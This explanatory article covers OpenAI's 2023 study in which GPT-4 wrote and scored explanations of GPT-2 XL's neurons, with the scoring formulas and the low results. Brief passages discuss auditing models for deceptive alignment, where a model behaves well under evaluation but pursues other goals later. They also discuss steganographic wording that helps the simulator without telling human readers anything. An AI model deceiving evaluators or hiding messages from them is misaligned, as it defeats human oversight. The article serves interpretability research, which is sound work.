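# OpenAI's self-reported low scores for automatically generated neuron explanations

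## Why OpenAI set GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons

In May 2023, OpenAI researchers used the language model GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They also used GPT-4 to score the explanations. Most of the explanations scored poorly, and OpenAI said so when it announced the research.

The work belongs to interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks. OpenAI said this matters for safety because a model's outputs might not reveal whether it relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. One simple approach is to study a network's parts one at a time to find out what each does, and OpenAI started with the neurons.

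### Neurons and activations

GPT-2 processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which then works on each token's list separately. A neuron, in this study, is one unit in a feed-forward part. Written out for a single neuron, number $i$ in its layer, the formula in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) comes to

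$$a_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of numbers for one token. In GPT-2 XL, that list has 1,600 entries and each layer has 6,400 neurons, so $i$ runs from 1 to 6,400 (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024, *Neuropsychology of AI*). Each neuron multiplies the 1,600 entries by its own weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b_i$, and passes the sum through $\sigma$, a fixed curve that leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. The result, $a_i$, is the neuron's activation for that token. The feed-forward part then multiplies the activation by another 1,600 weights, and the model adds the products back into the token's list. A neuron whose activation is close to zero therefore changes almost nothing at that point in the text.

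The same word can activate a neuron strongly in one sentence and not at all in another, because attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens.

GPT-4 described one neuron in GPT-2 XL as responding to "years, specifically four-digit years". In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show that the neuron activates on "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba, which is consistent with this explanation. But it fails to activate on "2003" in another sentence, and it activates in a sentence about revamping a website, which contains no year.

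Other explanations are similar. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* includes a sample in which one neuron "fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". InfoQ's *OpenAI is Using GPT-4 to Explain Neurons' Behavior in GPT-2* (2023) mentions a neuron for phrases of certainty and confidence, and another for things done correctly.

An "explanation" here describes only the text on which a neuron activates, not what the model then does with the activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" would fit both cases.

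### 307,200 neurons

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, arranged in 48 layers of 6,400. To explain one by hand, a person reads text excerpts marked with the neuron's activations, guesses what the passages with high activations have in common, and checks the guess on more excerpts. At five minutes per neuron, which is probably optimistic, explaining them all would take one person 25,600 hours, or almost thirteen years of full-time work.

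Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that OpenAI recorded activations on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, which makes nearly four million numbers for every neuron. Lee and colleagues call human labelling at this scale "extremely labour intensive", even where the neurons have a clear meaning. GPT-2 XL was a small model by 2023 standards, and OpenAI's stated worry was about networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, where inspection by hand is hardly an option.

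Several automatic methods could already label neurons in vision models before OpenAI's project. For language models, Lee and colleagues note that many earlier techniques either needed a person or could detect only simple things such as a single token. In September 2023, Huang and colleagues described OpenAI's project as the largest attempt to date to generate explanations of a language model automatically.

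OpenAI's procedure uses GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the subject model. GPT-4 first acts as the explainer. It reads a handful of excerpts on which a neuron activated most strongly, together with the activations, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then acts as the simulator, using only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation scores well if the predictions rise and fall with the real activations.

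### Neurons that respond to several things

The procedure assumes that a neuron's behavior can be explained briefly, which may not be true of many neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In a well-known example from Inception v1, an image-recognition network, a single neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons. It can fit them in by spreading each one over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many things. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) describes polysemanticity as a major obstacle to treating neurons as the meaningful units of a model, because it makes a simple explanation much harder to find.

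A one-line explanation can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose a neuron activates on legal phrases, Hebrew script and DNA sequences. The explanation "legal phrases" is correct but incomplete, so a simulator given only those words will predict no activation on the Hebrew or the DNA. "Specialised text" covers all three, but also a lot of text on which the neuron does not activate. Listing everything the neuron activates on works as long as the list is short.

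The way the explainer gets its evidence can make this worse. GPT-4 saw the five excerpts with the highest activations, and if all five happen to be legal text then nothing in front of it hints at the rest. Pichat and colleagues, who later reused OpenAI's data, make a version of this complaint. They think that looking only at the most extreme activations may pick out a very limited part of what a neuron responds to, and for their own study they took each neuron's 100 most activating tokens on average. (That choice has a cost too, which they admit: averaging over contexts hides the neurons that depend on context.)

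A low score has at least two possible causes. The explainer may have missed a description that a better explainer would have found, or the neuron may have no short description. OpenAI allowed for the second in its announcement, writing that neurons could be highly polysemantic, or could represent single concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. Lee and colleagues think both causes contribute to low scores in GPT-2 XL. A low score alone does not show which cause is responsible. The difference matters for deciding what to do next, because a better explainer helps with the first problem but does very little for the second.

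### The plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI presented the project as part of a plan it had published nine months earlier. That plan, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), divides the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, into three "pillars": training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and training them to do alignment research. The neuron project falls under the third.

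OpenAI justified that pillar by saying that it knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI systems became, and that it expected finding one to be very difficult. It considered it more pragmatic to build an AI system that could make progress on alignment research faster and better than people can, then hand over more and more of the work to it while people moved towards reviewing. This relies on the belief, stated in the plan, that judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it.

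Explaining neurons suits such a plan well because the work divides into hundreds of thousands of small, nearly identical jobs, and there are recorded activations to check each answer against. The project went further than the plan's division of labour by having GPT-4 do most of the reviewing as well as the writing. Contractors had a smaller role, writing some explanations as a human baseline and evaluating others.

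OpenAI also admitted in the 2022 plan that its approach underemphasised interpretability and that the company was "currently underinvested" in it, which helps to explain the timing.

In 2023, OpenAI hoped that its automated explanations would improve over time. Its announcement presented the approach as attractive because it keeps pace with AI development: as models become more intelligent and more helpful as assistants, the explanations should get better. On this view, the poor average score in 2023 is a starting point. The study offered some support for this, since more capable explainers earned higher average scores. But the method worked worse on larger subject models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university class notes on the paper, describes the gain from better explainers as slow and the loss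 from larger subject models as steep. OpenAI eventually wants to interpret its largest models, so explainers would have to improve faster than their subjects become harder to explain, and the 2023 results give no strong reason to expect that.

The Decoder reports that the researchers wanted to eventually audit models for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while people evaluate it but would pursue different goals once in use. In the study, a strong model explained a weak one, but a company auditing its strongest model has no stronger one to use, and it may not know whether it can trust the model that writes the explanations. The researchers hoped that smaller models they could trust would be good enough for a full audit, or that applying them to interpretability would at least teach people enough to design better audits.

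Two months later, in July 2023, OpenAI set itself the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It named automated interpretability, meaning an automatic search for problems in a model's internals, as one way to check that such a system was aligned.

### The authors and what they released

OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* on 9 May 2023. Its ten authors are Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata, Leo Gao, Gabriel Goh, Jan Leike, Dan Mossing, William Saunders, Ilya Sutskever, Henk Tillman and Jeff Wu. According to the paper's contributions statement, Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons and showed that a simple version worked. Saunders devised the first method of simulation and scoring, and he and Wu led the project. Gao was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad. Leike and Wu had written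 the 2022 plan with John Schulman.

OpenAI released a large part of the material along with the paper. The README of the code repository, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists the following for GPT-2 XL:

- the explanation of each neuron, with its score and the simulated activations behind the score;
- recorded activations for each neuron, on the excerpts that activate it most, on samples from several lower ranges of activation, and on a completely random sample;
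- for each neuron, the other neurons with the strongest connections to it, which OpenAI calculated from the model's weights, and the tokens most closely tied to it;
- code for generating, simulating and scoring explanations;
- a web-based viewer in which anyone can look up a neuron and see its explanation beside the text that activates it.

There are also informal lists of neurons that the researchers found interesting. One list's title, which has a question mark, suggests that its neurons are "possibly monosemantic", meaning that each may respond to only one thing.

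In July 2023 OpenAI added explanations for GPT-2 Small, but warned that it had used a slightly different method and that the results are not directly comparable. At the end of August it reported a small error in the activation values.

The release let people outside OpenAI check the explanations against the neurons. Pichat and colleagues took activation values for the 12,800 neurons in the first two layers, while Lee and colleagues used the published scores to pick out neurons that GPT-4 had explained fairly well. Repeating OpenAI's own scoring was harder because the simulation step needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to different tokens, and OpenAI did not provide those for GPT-4 through its public interface. Lee and colleagues therefore had to use a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

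## How the May 2023 study scored an explanation

OpenAI scored an explanation by testing whether GPT-4 could use it to predict a neuron's activations on new text. Someone who knows what a neuron responds to should be able to predict where it will activate in an unfamiliar sentence.

### Writing the explanation

OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on a large set of excerpts from the model's training data and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, it then selected the excerpts with the highest activation on any single token, regardless of how the neuron responded to the rest of the excerpt.

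Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI searched 60,000 excerpts and showed GPT-4 the top five, while Atkinson and Feucht give 50,000 and 20. Five is the better supported figure. When Lee and colleagues ran OpenAI's own code, the explainer prompts averaged 2,338 tokens, including some worked examples. OpenAI's format uses about four tokens for every token of text, so 20 excerpts of 64 tokens would need more than 5,000 tokens, whereas five need about 1,280. OpenAI may have kept 20 top excerpts for each neuron and held some back for scoring, but that is a guess. The size of the search remains unsettled, but it makes little difference here because five excerpts are at most 0.01% of either total.

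The prompt listed each excerpt one token to a line, with the activation beside the token. OpenAI rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, which still showed which tokens activated the neuron most strongly, but very weak activations appeared as 0. Lee and colleagues complain that this layout is hard for a person to follow because a number interrupts the text after every token. The layout also uses many tokens. At 2,338 tokens per neuron, explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL would take about 718 million input tokens, before any scoring.

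### Predicting activations from the explanation alone

GPT-4 then started over as the simulator, with the explanation and some new text but none of the neuron's activations. Its task was to predict the activation on each token, again from 0 to 10. The prompt included a note that most activations would be 0 and a few example predictions for other neurons.

The obvious way to do this is to ask about one token at a time, which takes 64 separate prompts for a single excerpt. The code that OpenAI released also has a quicker way. It writes the word "unknown" beside every token and submits the whole excerpt at once, without asking GPT-4 to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, at every point in a text. The code looks at each place where "unknown" stands and reads off how much probability GPT-4 gave to the numbers 0 to 10 instead. It discards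 everything else, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and takes the average:

$$s_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k)$$

Here $p_t(k)$ is the rescaled probability of the number $k$ at token $t$, and $s_t$ is the predicted activation. If GPT-4 gives a 10% chance to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the prediction is 1.1.

Averaging lets the simulator's predictions reflect uncertainty. Given the explanation "legal phrases", it can predict 9 for "hereby" and 3 for "party", which might mean a party to a contract or a birthday party. Every earlier activation in the excerpt reads "unknown", so the simulator can't base its predictions on them and uses only the explanation, the text and the examples.

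The simulator may split text into tokens differently from GPT-2 XL, so the code has to match the two sets of tokens. When a line break merges with the token that follows it, the code enters a prediction of 0. These cases are unusual and probably explain very little of a low score.

### The correlation between predicted and real activations

The explanation score is the correlation coefficient between the predictions and the real activations. With $a_t$ for the neuron's real activation on token $t$, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ for the averages over all the tokens, it is

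$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \; \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The numerator grows when the predictions are above their average on the same tokens where the activations are above theirs. The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the predictions and activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

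In an invented example, a neuron activates mostly on the names of cities, and the text is "Trains from Leeds reach York before noon today", which has eight tokens. GPT-4 might propose either "names of cities" or "words about travel" as the explanation.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "names of cities" | Predicted from "words about travel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| from | 0 | 0 | 1 |
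| Leeds | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| reach | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| York | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noon | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| today | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column has an average of 2. For "names of cities", the top line of the formula comes to 82 and the bottom line to $\sqrt{98 \times 72} = 84$, so the score is 82/84, or about 0.98. The simulator missed the weak activation on "noon", but that lowers the score only slightly. For "words about travel", the top line is only 4 and the bottom line is $\sqrt{50 \times 72} = 60$, so the score is about 0.07. This explanation leads the simulator to put its highest prediction on "Trains", where the neuron doesn't activate. A reader might well accept the explanation, though, if the excerpts in the explainer's prompt all came from railway timetables.

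Correlation does not depend on the units. If the real activations in the table ran from 0 to 0.8 instead of 0 to 8, both scores would stay the same. This is convenient because the simulator uses a scale of 0 to 10 that has no fixed relation to a neuron's own values. But a high score shows only that the predicted sizes are right relative to each other, not that the sizes themselves are right.

OpenAI's code pools the tokens from all the scoring excerpts before it calculates the correlation. Predicting which excerpts contain activations at all therefore counts toward the score, which it wouldn't if each excerpt were scored separately and the results averaged. If the simulator predicts the same value for every token, the correlation's denominator is zero and the neuron gets no score.

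### What a score of 0.8 or 0.15 means

A correlation is easier to interpret when squared, because the square gives the share of the variance in the real activations (their spread around the average) that the predictions account for once they are scaled and shifted to fit as well as possible. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance. A score of 0.15, close to the average of 0.147 that Atkinson and Feucht give for neurons in layer 10, corresponds to about 2%. So an explanation that scores 0.8 accounts for nearly thirty times as much of the variance as one that scores 0.15, although its score is about five times as high.

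Bills and colleagues take a score of 0.8 or more as a sign that an explanation covers most of what a neuron does where it activates most strongly, at least according to GPT-4. GPT-4 made the predictions, and the claim covers only the neuron's strongest activations. The researchers also warn that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on text unlike what OpenAI used, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

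### Top-and-random and random-only scores

A score depends heavily on the text used for the comparison. Random excerpts have the advantage of showing what a neuron does on ordinary text, but a small sample can easily miss strong activations, which are rare for most neurons. If a neuron activates strongly on one token in 5,000, there is about an 88% chance that it won't do so on any of the 640 tokens in ten random 64-token excerpts. In that case, the correlation depends entirely on tiny fluctuations near zero, which no sensible explanation would mention.

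OpenAI therefore also reported a top-and-random score, which it calculated on a mix of random excerpts and some of the excerpts that activate the neuron most. The top excerpts ensure that there is some activation to predict. The random ones test whether the simulator predicts close to zero on text unrelated to the explanation.

The two kinds of score can differ widely even when the explanation and the simulator are the same. For example, a neuron's activation might jump to 8 whenever the neuron activates strongly, and also vary slightly on all tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The simulator might predict every jump perfectly but none of the slight variation. If one token in 20 in the mixed text has a jump, the jumps account for over 90% of the variance and the score is about 0.96. In a very large random sample, where one token in 5,000 has a jump, they account for only about 5% and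 the score is about 0.22. A low random-only score may therefore be weak evidence about whether the explanation correctly describes the neuron's strong activations.

The top-and-random score can also be too generous. For example, one neuron activates on legal phrases, Hebrew script and DNA sequences. If its top excerpts are nearly all legal text, the explanation "legal phrases" will do well on them, and a handful of random excerpts will rarely contain any Hebrew or DNA to show that the explanation is incomplete. Atkinson and Feucht see a purpose in this, because a neuron with several meanings may have no simple explanation, and the top-and-random score lets researchers test the method as if that problem no longer existed. That is reasonable, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much of GPT-2 XL the method explains.

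A description that is too broad can also score well. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the example of something that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall, because it predicts all the real activations, but low precision, because it also predicts many that don't happen. EleutherAI argues that the correlation could still be high. False predictions hardly ever arise on top-and-random text, because "stop" follows "don't" or "won't" in the top excerpts and most random excerpts do not contain "stop". Huang and colleagues later found high error rates even among the explanations with the best scores.

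### The ablation score

Correlation weights an error of a given size the same wherever it occurs in a text, even though a neuron's activation may determine the next word at one point and make no difference at another. The ablation score accounts for this by measuring how GPT-2 XL's output changes when simulated activations replace the real ones.

The test runs GPT-2 XL on a text as normal and records the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. It then runs the model again with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, and once more with every activation replaced by the neuron's average. The last run shows how much the output changes when the neuron carries no information about the text. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

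$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ stands for the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $n = s(x)$ means that the simulated activations have replaced those of neuron $n$, and $n = \mu$ means that its average has. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over texts. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For sets $P$ and $Q$ with midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

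$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different. AvgJSD is its average over all positions in the text.

Suppose replacing the neuron's activations with their average shifts the output by 0.010, and replacing them with the simulated activations shifts it by 0.004. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.004/0.010, or 0.6. Perfect predictions would score 1. Predictions no better than the constant average would score 0, and worse ones would score below 0.

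The ablation score, unlike the correlation, depends on the units of the predictions. A prediction of 7 on the simulator's scale must be converted into the neuron's own units before it can be used inside GPT-2 XL. A bad conversion would lower the ablation score even if the predictions rose and fell in exactly the right places.

Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the "gold standard" of the study's two methods, but OpenAI mostly used correlation because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute. Both methods need the simulator's predictions, and Bills and colleagues describe the overall procedure as "quite compute intensive". Correlation scoring then needs only the recorded activations and a little arithmetic, while ablation scoring needs extra runs of GPT-2 XL for each neuron.

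OpenAI checked correlation scores against ablation scores, found correlation a reasonable proxy, and then relied on correlation, which takes less compute. This is sensible for comparing methods over thousands of neurons, but it gives less assurance about any one neuron, because two measures can agree in general and still disagree in a particular case. Atkinson and Feucht say at one point that OpenAI proposed ablation scoring without using it. This is a little too strong, since Jeff Wu ran the first ablation experiments and Dan Mossing ran the final ones, according to the contributions statement in Bills and colleagues.

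### Whether people preferred the higher-scoring explanations

GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and used them to predict activations, so the wording of an explanation might help GPT-4 make predictions without telling a human reader anything useful. Atkinson and Feucht call this steganography, the hiding of a message inside another message. The risk is greater if researchers train a model to produce higher-scoring explanations, as OpenAI hoped to do, because the training would favour any wording that raised the score, whether or not people could understand it.

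OpenAI had people evaluate explanations and found that they preferred the ones with higher scores. This is good evidence against a hidden code, at least for explanations that no model had been trained to optimise. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because people can prefer one explanation to another when both are bad.

Ratings by Lee and colleagues suggest that human judges can be lenient. Five of the researchers rated explanations from 1 to 5 while looking at each neuron's activations in OpenAI's viewer, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. They used only neurons with a published score above 0.35. Explanations that GPT-4 wrote from OpenAI's original prompt averaged 4.37. Yet on neurons chosen by the same rule, such explanations had an average simulation score of only 0.23. Some of the gap may be due to the weaker simulator used in that test,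 GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. But people may also accept an explanation because it fits the highlighted text, without considering how often it would predict an activation elsewhere.

### Three reasons for a low score

A low score can result from a bad explanation, a neuron that no short sentence describes, or a weak simulator. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one part of the procedure while keeping the others fixed.

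Lee and colleagues tested the explanation step by keeping the simulator the same and changing only the explainer's prompt. They replaced OpenAI's long columns of numbers with the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, so some of the original explanations must have been worse than necessary. With GPT-4, the change made no significant difference (0.121 against 0.124). The stronger model could apparently handle the original format, but the scores were still low.

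OpenAI also built a set of "neuron puzzles" to test explainers. These are artificial activation patterns that its researchers designed around a known answer, so any wrong explanation is the explainer's error. The puzzles test whether an explainer can find a simple rule when there is one, but they don't measure how many real neurons follow a simple rule.

The simulator can fail even when the explanation is perfect. "Names of cities" is only useful to a simulator that can distinguish York the city from the Duke of York and judge whether the neuron will activate on the name or on the token after it. To separate this from other causes of a low score, a researcher can give the same explanation to a person and compare their predictions with the simulator's. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators improved with size in OpenAI's study but had not reached human performance. Some correct explanations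 therefore probably scored lower than they should have, though we can't tell from that comparison by how much for any given neuron.

It is harder to show that a neuron has no short description. If a researcher tries a better explainer and a better simulator and the score stays low, a short description is less likely to exist, but nobody can try every possible sentence. Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores to both the neurons and the method, but do not say how much each contributes.

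## The scores OpenAI reported, and its attempts to raise them

The average explanation score across GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons was about 0.15. An explanation with that score accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reuses OpenAI's activation data, gives the 0.15 average in its summary of OpenAI's results. OpenAI tried four ways of raising the scores. The largest known gain came from searching the model for other patterns that were easier to explain than its neurons.

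### A low average and a thin top end

Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI scored each explanation on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The figure of 0.15 is therefore probably an average of top-and-random scores. Atkinson and Feucht call the top-and-random scores "more encouraging", which suggests that the average on random text alone was lower. Some neurons scored well even on random text, and OpenAI's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, includes a list of them.

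Lee and colleagues reran the procedure on 480 random neurons, ten from each layer, and got an average score of 0.121. Their simulator was weaker than OpenAI's, so a slightly lower average is to be expected. The two averages are close enough to suggest that OpenAI's result was not peculiar to its own set-up.

OpenAI announced that it had found over 1,000 neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700 in the released data, or about 0.6%. The counts are compatible because OpenAI gave only a minimum, but that minimum is easy to mistake for a total. Pichat and colleagues, for example, write that "only 1,000 neurons" scored above 0.8.

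Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 beats roughly 98.5% of neurons. If that percentage covers the whole model, about 4,600 neurons score above 0.718, of which some 2,900 score below 0.8 and about 1,700 score at least 0.8. Each score is based on only 640 tokens, so chance will lift some neurons above 0.8 and drop others below it. More are likely to be lifted than dropped, because fewer neurons are above 0.8 than just below it. The number that would still score at least 0.8 on a much larger sample is therefore probably somewhat below 1,700.

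The 1,700 highest-scoring neurons have almost no effect on the average score of 0.15. Even if they all scored 0.9, they would contribute only 0.005 to it. To raise the average noticeably, OpenAI would have had to improve the explanations of the other 305,500.

Many of the high-scoring explanations describe a simple group of words. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8, and their examples include "days of the week", "color-related words" and "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities". A stranger one, "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots", reads like an attempt to fit two topics into one description. OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, and said that GPT-4 did not understand many of the interesting ones.

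### Later layers and larger models

Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 neurons with the highest published scores are in early layers. Atkinson and Feucht also report that scores fall with depth, and they put the average for layer 10 at 0.147, almost the same as the average for the whole model.

OpenAI numbers the layers from 0, so ten layers come before layer 10 and 37 come after it. For layer 10's average to be this close to the overall average, the ten earlier layers must exceed it by nearly four times as much, per layer, as the 37 later ones fall short of it. If the two averages use the same kind of score, the first few layers probably score much higher than the rest, with most of the decline over by layer 10.

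The later layers still contain some neurons that GPT-4 explained fairly well. For their own tests, Lee and colleagues drew 20 neurons with published scores above 0.35 from each layer. All 48 layers therefore had at least 20 such neurons, though that is only 0.3% of a layer.

One likely reason for the decline is that a neuron in an early layer receives input that still mostly reflects the current token, while each later layer mixes in more of the surrounding text. Pichat and colleagues cite earlier research that found that the first layers respond more to the forms of words, and later layers more to the grammar and meaning of sentences. An explanation like "color-related words" suits a neuron in an early layer, but a neuron that depends on how a sentence has developed over the last thirty tokens needs a longer description.

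Some neurons also activate according to which token is likely to come next. Pichat and colleagues mention one from OpenAI's study that activates where the next token is likely to be "from". The tokens on which it activates may have little in common, so an explanation based only on what they share will miss the pattern. The contributions statement in Bills and colleagues credits Dan Mossing with OpenAI's experiments on explanations based on the next token.

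OpenAI suggested that scores might also have fallen as the subject model grew because later layers are harder to explain. For example, suppose the first six layers of any model average 0.4 and every later layer averages 0.1. A 12-layer model would then average 0.25 and a 48-layer model about 0.14, although the first six layers are equally easy to explain in both. Larger models also tend to have more neurons in each layer, so the number of well-explained neurons could rise while the average fell.

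If scores fell within the same layer as models grew, that would be worse for OpenAI's plans, because it would mean larger models use their neurons in ways that are harder to describe, even near the input. Researchers would need to compare matching layers across models of different sizes to tell the two cases apart. But even the milder case is a serious problem for a safety audit. A good account of the first six layers, which deal mostly with individual words, is of little use to an auditor looking for deception if the other 42 remain unexplained.

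### Explanations by people, and a table of averages

OpenAI's researchers wrote some explanations themselves early in the project, and the company also paid contractors to write them. The contractors' explanations scored better than GPT-4's. OpenAI did not give the size of the gap in its announcement, but Pichat and colleagues report that the human explanations also scored low.

The human contractors outscored GPT-4, but it matters more that their scores were also low. If they had scored 0.7 where GPT-4 scored 0.15, we could conclude that good short explanations existed and that GPT-4 had failed to find them. Since both did badly, GPT-4's skill at writing explanations can account for only part of the problem. Even a human average of 0.3, twice GPT-4's, would correspond to only 9% of the variance.

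Explanations could score higher than the ones humans wrote, however. A contractor summarising a handful of excerpts can miss the same things as GPT-4 and, after thousands of neurons, may put less effort into the next one than a researcher would put into a neuron of particular interest. A weak simulator could also lower the scores of good explanations, whoever wrote them.

OpenAI's other comparison used no verbal explanations. Its researchers recorded each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary, then used this table to predict activations on new text. If a neuron's average on "York" was 6, the table predicted 6 for every "York", whether the sentence was about the city or the Duke of York.

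The table has a useful property. If the averages come from plenty of text of the same kind as the scoring text, no method that ignores context can get a higher correlation. Its score is

$$\rho_{\text{table}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}}$$

Here $x$ is the current token, $a$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathbb{E}[a \mid x]$ is its average activation on that token. The fraction is the share of the variance in activation that depends only on the current token, and the rest comes from context.

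For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on "stop" when it follows "don't", and 0 everywhere else. Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron during the project, but these numbers are invented. If half of all uses of "stop" follow "don't", the table predicts 5 for each use. In a sample of 640 tokens with four uses of "stop", two of them after "don't", the table scores 0.71. The explanation "the word 'stop'" also scores 0.71, because it too leads to a single prediction for all four uses, and the correlation is the same whether that prediction is 5 or 10. An explanation that mentions "don't" can score 1.

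An explanation that clearly beats the table has captured something about context. OpenAI used the comparison this way. Mossing found many of the less obvious neurons, including some that respond to similes, by looking for those that the table predicted badly. The Ecosyste.ms copy of the README also mentions a list of neurons that explanations based on activations capture and explanations based on tokens do not.

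OpenAI also gave GPT-4 the tokens with the highest averages in the table and asked it to explain those. This tests how much information is lost when a short phrase replaces a long list of numbers. A table can hold a separate value for each of "ran", "walked" and "hopped", but if the explanation is just "words for moving on foot", the simulator has to guess which of them activates the neuron most. Atkinson and Feucht compare both baselines with the ordinary explanations at each layer to illustrate how low the scores were and how they declined with depth.

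### Revising explanations against counterexamples

Many of GPT-4's explanations were too broad, using general terms where, according to Pichat and colleagues, narrower ones would have fitted the data better. This may be partly because the five excerpts in its prompt contained few near misses. If all five mention Wednesday, for example, they may not show whether the neuron also responds to Thursday.

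Pichat and colleagues report that showing GPT-4 some weaker activations lowered the scores. Adding more of the strongest excerpts made no significant difference. Half of the scoring excerpts contained the neuron's strongest activations, which may help to explain the drop. An explanation that concentrated on those activations had an advantage over one that also tried to cover the weaker ones.

In OpenAI's revision method, GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples to its own explanation of a neuron. The researchers ran these through GPT-2 XL to see how the neuron responded, and GPT-4 then used the results to revise the explanation.

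Huang and colleagues examined a neuron that GPT-4 had explained as responding to "days of the week". It activates on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. A model looking for counterexamples would very likely try another day of the week, and could then narrow the explanation.

OpenAI says that revising its explanations increased their scores, while The Decoder says that such approaches improved the explanations "somewhat". Finding useful counterexamples seems to have taken some work. The contributions statement in Bills and colleagues credits Gao and Mossing with "many crucial investigations into negative finding", which probably means searching for text on which an explanation wrongly predicts activation.

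A small gain in the score may understate how much revision improved the explanations. If a revision removes a false prediction about a word that appears in one excerpt in 200, there is only about a 2.5% chance that any of the five random scoring excerpts contains that word. The revised explanation is more accurate, but its score will usually stay the same.

Revision also helps mainly with explanations that are too broad, and much less with neurons that have several unrelated meanings. If the initial explanation is "legal phrases", GPT-4 can generate legal phrases that fail to activate the neuron, but the explanation gives it no particular reason to try Hebrew or DNA sequences, even if the neuron responds to both.

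Lee and colleagues say the explanations in OpenAI's public viewer had gone through "additional refining steps". If those steps were revisions, the published scores already include any improvement from revision. Revision might also explain why Huang and colleagues counted more neurons above 0.8 than OpenAI had announced, though this is a guess.

### Using a stronger explainer

OpenAI had models of different sizes write explanations, and the average score rose with the explainer's capability. This result is the most direct evidence for the company's belief that explanations will get better as AI does, although Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow.

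Part of the gain may have little to do with understanding neurons. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 disappeared when Lee and colleagues switched to their simpler prompt, so GPT-4 may have been better mainly at handling OpenAI's prompt format. This is only weak evidence about OpenAI's own experiments, because the two models explained different samples of neurons and both tests used the weaker simulator.

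Human ratings differed much more between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than simulated scores did. With OpenAI's prompt, the researchers gave GPT-4's explanations an average rating of 4.37 out of 5 and GPT-3.5's only 3.49. On neurons selected by the same rule, GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher simulated score, 0.242 compared with 0.228 for GPT-4. A better explainer can apparently write explanations that people prefer without making the neuron's activations any easier to predict.

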